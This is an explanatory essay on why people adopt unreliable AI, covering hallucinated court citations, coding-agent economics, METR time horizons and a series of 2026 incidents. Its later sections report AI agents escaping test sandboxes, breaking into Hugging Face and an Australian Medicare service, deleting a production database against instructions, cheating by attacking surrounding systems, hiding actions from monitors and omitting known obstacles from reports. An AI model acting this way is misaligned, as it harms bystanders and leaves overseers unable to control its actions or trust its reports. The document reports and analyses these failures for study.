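Court filings are unusual because an opponent and a judge both have reason to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, he and a colleague stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He punished them mainly for not checking the citations and then refusing to admit the problem, rather than for using ChatGPT.

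The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 entries by May 17, 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 2,184 on October 10, of which 1,492 were American. The list grew by an average of five a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions.

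People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587. Vaquill's yearly counts for lawyers appear below, next to ChatGPT's latest user figure for each year.

| Year | ChatGPT's weekly users | US decisions involving lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 100 million (November) | 4 |
| 2024 | 300 million (December) | 14 |
| 2025 | 800 million (October) | 207 |
| 2026 | 1.2 billion (September) | 361 (to October) |

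Between 2023 and 2025 the number of decisions grew about fiftyfold, while the number of ChatGPT users grew eightfold. The faster growth in decisions doesn't show that the assistants became less accurate, because more lawyers began using them, judges and opponents learned what to look for, and more people reported cases to Charlotin. Nobody knows how many filings contained false citations that went unchallenged.

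According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), an analysis of 3,609 errors found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescribed cases are probably undercounted, because someone has to read the decision to catch the error, while a quick search is enough to expose an invented case.

The penalties have grown, but they are still small on average. The largest in Vaquill's count of American lawyers is $110,204, in an Oregon case, and the median is $3,000. Courts named a sum in only 158 of the 587 cases. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 361 decisions of 2026 amount to one for every 3,600 lawyers. If each decision had cost one lawyer $3,000, the average cost per lawyer would have been 83 cents. A lawyer who never checks citations runs a much greater risk than the average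 lawyer, and may also lose his reputation or job. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience who resigned over an AI-written brief.

Some of the harm falls on people who never used the assistant. The same article describes a New York court that entered judgment against a party because that party's lawyer kept filing false citations despite warnings. Opposing parties have to spend time and money searching for cases that don't exist.

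Judges have been careless too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal court in Mississippi that temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. A law clerk had used AI to draft the order, which cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case.

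### The Air Canada ruling and Deloitte's refund

A company may have to honor what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT came out, so it probably didn't run on a modern language model, but the ruling would apply equally to one that did.

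In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the last installment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on the welfare system. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted words that a judge had never written. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. A university researcher noticed the false references after the government had accepted and published the report.

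In these cases the lawyers, the airline and the consultants paid, while the companies that made the AI did not. The airline and the consultants had some control over whether anyone checked the output. Moffatt, like most customers, had no reason to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

### Why people kept using them

One explanation is that most errors do little harm or are easy to catch. If an assistant is wrong 20% of the time, the user doesn't check, and the alternative is no answer at all, the adoption rule favors using it as long as a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. This condition holds for dinner or gift suggestions, but not for doses of medicine. Users can often check an answer just by reading it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about two thirds of requests for help with writing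 were to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied.

The court cases show that people don't always check, even when checking takes little effort. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes at most, and lawyers have known since 2023 that skipping it can cost them thousands of dollars. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a draft with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. His clerk found invented quotations in it, so he asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000.

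A second explanation is that users miss many errors and so overestimate how often the assistant is right. If an assistant is wrong 20% of the time and its user notices only a quarter of the errors, it will seem right 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, the user will then rely on it until the harm from a wrong answer is 19 times the benefit of a right one, instead of four times. The false references in Deloitte's report show how easily a buyer can miss such errors. But this can't explain everything, since more than half of the people in Gillespie and colleagues' survey were unwilling to trust AI, and many of them used it regularly.

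A third possible explanation is that the assistants attracted more users by improving, but this cannot be the main reason for the early growth. ChatGPT already had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, when the BBC found significant problems in half of the assistants' answers about its news, and the models of 2023 were presumably worse. Improvement may have contributed more to the growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion, but new features, lower prices and habit could also explain that.

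As assistants become more accurate, people can also become less careful. Charlotin told a public radio reporter that lawyers keep getting caught because "AI is just too good — but not perfect" (KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026)). A lawyer would soon learn to look up every citation if one in three were false, but if only one in a hundred is false, he may check the first fifty, find nothing wrong and stop. The chance of finding no false citation in those fifty is 61%, assuming the errors are independent.

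The first two explanations seem the most important. People use assistants for many tasks where an error hardly matters and, because they see few errors, then rely on them for tasks where an error does matter.

### Whether people use them less where errors cost more

Industry figures don't suggest that buyers follow the adoption rule closely. If they did, they would use chat assistants less where a mistake is serious, unless they could easily check the work. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in early May 2026, compared with about 14% of retail firms and 19.8% of firms overall. Mistakes are surely at least as serious in a bank as in a shop. The most likely reason for the difference is that banks and insurers do far more of the reading, writing and calculating that AI can help with.

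Firms may still be cautious about particular tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. A bank that uses AI to write advertisements but not to approve loans still counts as a user. Large firms, which use AI most, can also more easily afford to have someone check its output.

Individuals seem less cautious. Health is one of the most common subjects people discuss with ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE, 2026), even though mistakes about health can be among the most harmful. Some of these people will check the answer with a doctor, and others are only curious about a minor complaint.

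Others have no good alternative. People representing themselves account for about 60% of the American decisions on Charlotin's list. A false citation might lose them their case, so their L is high. But many can't afford a lawyer, so u, the value of their next best option, is low. An assistant that is often wrong may still be the best help they can get, especially if they look up the cases it cites.

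## Coding agents that often fail

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software over many steps with little human direction. Given a request in ordinary language, it reads the existing code, edits it, runs the program and tries again if something breaks. Google says that AI writes 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both companies sell coding agents, so neither is a neutral source. Anthropic's figure also leaves out the attempts its programmers threw away.

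### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

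*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete at a given success rate, were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for this pattern. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a human would need. Its chance of success then halves over every period of length h, where h is its 50% horizon, much as a radioactive sample decays. Its success rate on a task of length t is

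2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 71% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. These are the rates to expect if a task is a chain of steps and the agent cannot recover from a mistake in any of them.

Solving for t gives a horizon of h × log₂(1/s) at any success rate s. The 80% horizon is 0.32h and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h, or about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula gives it an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15.

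The prediction was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the suite of tasks METR was using then. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It implies that Opus 4.5 would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, while METR's curve puts the failure rate at 20%.

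### What the gap suggests

The most likely explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent, so an agent that completes many five-hour tasks still fails some short ones. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest.

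Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve that lets the rate change during a task and found that, for every model, it fell as the task went on. With Hamilton's typical parameter value for AI agents, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which closes most of the gap.

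However, an agent does not necessarily become less likely to fail as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Distinguishing these possibilities requires repeated attempts at the same task. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's older data suggests that the failure rate of five leading models rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded, but this result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

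Some of the gap may come from METR's method, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon (METR, 2026). Using other reasonable curves raises recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, but even doubling 27 minutes gives only 54. The 50% horizon is also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and at the bottom of that range Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. The gap is therefore good evidence against using the 50% horizon to work out which tasks an agent can do reliably, but weak evidence for any particular theory of how agents fail.

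Nobody knows agents' 99% horizon, the length of task they can complete 99% of the time. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR (2026) estimates that measuring such horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, which is more than it had for all lengths combined.

### The longest horizons

METR has also had trouble measuring its best models at the 50% level. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Few of those tasks were too hard for the best models, and METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of the 31 that were supposed to take eight hours or more. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

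On November 20, 2026, METR published results that included longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success was a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

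Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks behind the original chart are unrealistic, partly because a computer can score all of them and mistakes have consequences in few of them. This is a serious problem for predicting which jobs AI will replace. But the same features make the tasks resemble the programming work in which failures do the least harm, which is where one would expect firms to use an unreliable agent first.

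### Why a 50% success rate can be good enough

Programmers have long had ways to limit the harm from mistakes, because they make so many themselves. Version control software keeps every earlier version of the code, so they can undo a bad change in seconds. Automated tests run the program on known inputs and report any wrong results. A programmer then submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. If these checks catch a failure, the programmer loses only the work on that attempt.

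In the adoption rule, version control lowers L, the loss from a failure, and automated tests lower m, the cost of checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programmer whose time is worth $100 an hour needs an hour to write a certain change. He can try an agent first and write the change himself if the agent fails. Each success saves him $100, and each failure wastes $20 of his time. The agent succeeds half the time, its running cost is negligible, and he always notices when it has failed. The value of u is zero because he is comparing the agent with writing everything by hand.

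| Time spent checking each attempt | Checking cost (m) | Break-even success rate | Average gain per task at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes | $5 | 20.8% | $35 |
| 12 minutes | $20 | 33.3% | $20 |
| 24 minutes | $40 | 50.0% | $0 |
| 36 minutes | $60 | 66.7% | −$20 |
| 60 minutes | $100 | 100.0% | −$60 |

If automated tests do most of the checking, an agent that fails half the time saves him $35 a task, and even one that fails three times in four would be worth using. If he has to spend more than 24 minutes reading its code, he should write the change himself. If checking a change takes as long as writing it, even an agent that never failed wouldn't save him money.

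When checking takes little effort, a developer can also run the agent several times and keep an attempt that passes. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. But if the agent always fails a third of the tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's example, rerunning it can never raise its success rate above 67%. The developer would do better to learn which tasks it can't do and stop giving it those.

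People who do difficult technical work also fail often. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, two of the leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on the same problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress too, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. Without that check, someone would have based further work on those false gains.

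### What firms get from coding agents

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized software company where programmers came to use agents heavily. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

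AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is an increase of 46%. Using two other methods, they estimated average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it set no limit on spending and had many new projects.

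Spending on Claude Code, the main agent, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 the following April. That is about $19 per pull request, including the cost of failed attempts. If a pull request saves even half an hour of a programmer's time, the agent's fee matters much less than the time people spend checking its work.

More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It found that autonomous agents, together with earlier AI tools, led developers to save 180% more code changes. But MIT Sloan reports that developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than those who didn't, and that app downloads did not rise to match. The gap between code written and software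 released was even wider for agents that work alongside the programmer, which, according to IT Brew, increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release, and AI is a poor substitute for people at those stages. Their results imply that a firm will overestimate B, the benefit of a success, and therefore what the agent is worth, if it values each extra pull request as highly as its earlier ones.

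Programmers can also be wrong about whether an agent helps them. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that in a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on familiar code when they used AI, but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's later estimates don't reliably show how much they help. Wide adoption therefore doesn't prove that every firm that uses agents benefits. Some firms may have adopted them because they expected gains, or because managers required it.

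### When review can't keep up

At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

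Code quality did not suddenly drop afterward. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the fear that AI would quickly fill the code with obvious errors. But both measures depend on someone noticing a problem soon after the merge, so they would miss a flaw that causes no trouble for a year.

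Approving code without reading it lowers m but lets more failures through, and those cost far more than a discarded attempt. Take the programmer who spends three minutes checking each change, and suppose that every bug he misses costs the firm $2,000. If he catches 99% of the agent's failures, the firm still gains about $25 a task. If he catches 90%, the firm loses about $64 a task, even though the agent is just as reliable.

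Security flaws are especially likely to get past testing, because tests mostly confirm that a program does what it should with normal inputs. A buffer overflow, for example, may cause no trouble until an attacker exploits it. Customers whose data the attacker steals bear part of the loss, so the firm may check too little. More careful testing can find many of these flaws. A capable agent could do some of it, but the agent has to look for misuse that the programmer did not think of.

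### When nobody can discard the failure

Some failures cause damage before anyone can check the work. In 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. Version control protects code but not the data that a running program changes, so nobody can undo such a deletion without a separate backup.

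Accidents like this make it hard to learn an agent's average loss from experience. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose one failure in 10,000 destroys data worth $1 million. That adds $100 to the average loss per failure and turns the programmer's gain of $35 a task into a loss of $15. But after 5,000 tasks there is a 78% chance that it has never happened, in which case the agent would appear to have saved him money. Firms can reduce this risk by keeping backups and denying the agent access to live data, although some agents in 2026 got around their restrictions.

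### Research on agent reliability

Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted that the market would discourage AI that was too error-prone, have since studied the reliability of agents with other Princeton researchers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail.

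Their measure of consistency distinguishes between agents with the same overall success rate. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, then average over all tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both succeed 50% of the time, but a firm could give the first agent only the tasks it always solves and rely on the results.

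Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency remained low, and many models still did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Safety did improve, with the newest models breaking the rules of the customer service tasks much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results come from only two sets of tasks, neither mainly about programming, so they are limited evidence about coding agents. The researchers did not study misalignment, and they point out that an agent could behave consistently while pursuing aims its users did not intend.

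Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because people review the output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be a useful assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier predicted that the market would reject poorly controlled AI. The use of coding assistants fits that prediction better than the adoption figures alone suggest, because a programmer who reads every change is in control. But the company in He and colleagues' study had begun to approve some AI-written changes automatically.

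## AI agent incidents and withheld releases in 2026

When a programmer throws away an agent's bad code, the loss usually stays within the firm, but in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of unrelated organizations. The agents were being trained or tested, so customers had no say. Their developers then paused some of their work, and OpenAI held back a new model shortly before its planned release. These events are the most direct test so far of the claim that unreliable AI would not be deployed.

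### The break-ins

Over a weekend in July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not direct the attack and did not know about it for several days.

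Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In an August report, OpenAI admitted that it had missed several signs, weeks before the attack, that its models were breaking out of their test environments (described in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

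An earlier break-in, from June, came to light later. During training, an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. It couldn't find the figures, so it gained access to a private part of the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and downloaded internal files and login details. smartmania.cz's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model did not reach patient records. OpenAI apologized on September 28 and admitted it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. By early October, the number of affected Australian institutions had risen to five.

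On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. They happened in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, though the models had been told they had none. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to models that explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests.

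The first of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. A congressional letter to the company, published by Rep. Casar's office, notes that Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI came forward. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents.

These were cases of misalignment rather than random faults. The model that entered the Medicare service was trying to complete an ordinary research task and succeeded at several difficult steps that nobody wanted it to take. A less capable model might have given up. The incidents also harmed bystanders, since Hugging Face and the Australian agencies were not OpenAI's customers for these experiments. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to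 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the July disclosures, and OpenAI did so again in September. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

| Decision | Start | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July attack | Resumed after two weeks |
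| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | After the July attack | Started again on August 28 |
| Anthropic pauses outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills | After the July incidents | Resumed by August 31 under new rules |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement learning tasks | After the July incidents | Some still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | September 20 | Resumed on October 1 |
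| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Released a successor on November 17 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that the company's new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If the monitoring finds a likely serious violation, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

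Those measures did not prevent the September incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed training with internet access blocked.

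On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a pilot review they had conducted earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards on its products, but the two organizations had not verified this.

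All the pauses affected research and testing rather than products on sale. They show that developers will stop work for a few weeks after their models cause harm, a weaker response than the claim about unreliable AI predicts. But that claim is about what companies sell, so OpenAI's decisions about releasing its Astra models are better evidence.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after delaying parts of its development to strengthen the safeguards. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that meant it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model, but only a small group of testers would initially have access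 to its most advanced hacking abilities.

This restriction is mostly evidence about misuse rather than unreliability, because OpenAI feared that attackers would use Astra successfully. The company was willing to disappoint some honest customers to prevent this. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to fix their own security flaws. Hugging Face had already run into that problem when its staff tried to analyze the July attack with commercial AI models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers instead.

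OpenAI also worried about what Astra might do without a malicious user. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very difficult or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. These are the company's figures for its own product, but they suggest that it considered obedience a selling point. In the launch post, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate work to Astra "with greater confidence".

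### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October. reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about what it had and hadn't done and at staying within its authorized scope. It sometimes continued without asking the user or used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

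The two kinds of change may have been connected. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", a tendency to stop before the task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while getting it to push through obstacles. Training an agent to ask permission less often can make it less tiresome to use but also less reliable, and an agent that never asks can do serious damage.

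OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the claim about unreliable AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that if a robot sent to get paperclips tried to steal them, its operators would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI found a milder version of this fault before releasing the model to customers and went back to work on it. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

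OpenAI also gave up less by withholding the model than it would have if the model had been its only good product. In the adoption rule, u, the value of the next best option, was high for OpenAI because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which behaved better and had been on sale for less than four weeks. The company might have decided differently if its newest product had been a year old and a rival had just overtaken it. OpenAI also released a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October.

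OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1 and days before Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was due to sell shares to the public (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes the safety report published with the model, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

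Leaving out a known obstacle is similar to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, though the fault may have been milder or rarer in the model it released. OpenAI released that model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz thinks even the similar scores are bad news, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. At the least, OpenAI does not require each new model to be as honest as the last in every respect. It accepted some loss of honesty for a more capable product, as a buyer following the adoption rule might.

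### Sales during the incidents

Customers kept buying from OpenAI in the months of the attack and the first pause. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026, to $10 billion in the third, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cites an unnamed person familiar with the figures. Bloomberg credits new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

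Reports of annualized revenue, the yearly total if sales continued at their current pace, need more care. Press reports based on unnamed sources put it at over $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September, which would be extraordinary growth for six weeks. But *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the $70 billion figure later came down to about $50 billion, partly because of accounting differences. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue of $10 billion much better, since that equals $40 billion a year and sales were rising.

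Businesses accounted for most of the growth. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the quarter, and Blake reports that it passed half of the total. If it rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, businesses supplied roughly three quarters of the increase. They probably knew more about the break-ins than ordinary ChatGPT users did. Trade publications covered the break-ins at length, and in *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change*, ITPro asked security experts what corporate technology managers should learn from the breach. The experts did not consider it unprecedented.

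One of the products behind this growth was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The version customers bought had safeguards that the test version lacked, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. Buyers could not easily check this, but they could reasonably think the attack was weak evidence of how Sol would behave in their own offices.

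Anthropic's figures also suggest that customers did not punish misbehavior. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter. Growth had been more than 140% a quarter earlier, but OpenAI's growth sped up even though its incident was more notorious. Competition explains this pattern better than fear does. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so comparing the changes is safer than comparing the totals.

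The best sign of damage to OpenAI was a later plateau in its revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections. The plateau began just after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and apologized to Australia. Some customers may have left because of the incidents, but the revenue total can't separate them from any who wanted the missing model, moved to Anthropic for its coding tools or paid less after the price cuts.

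If revenue had kept growing by 50% a quarter, OpenAI would have earned about $1.2 billion more in October and November than it did at a constant rate of $50 billion a year. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI less than that, since such fast growth rarely lasts and prices were falling. For comparison, OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter alone was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

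### What moved the developers

Sales were rising, so lost sales can't explain the August pauses, but fear of losing sales later may have influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. Businesses had become OpenAI's main source of growth, and many were buying agents to work inside their own systems. A firm whose agent exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did has a good reason to cancel. Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 would have harmed its own customers.

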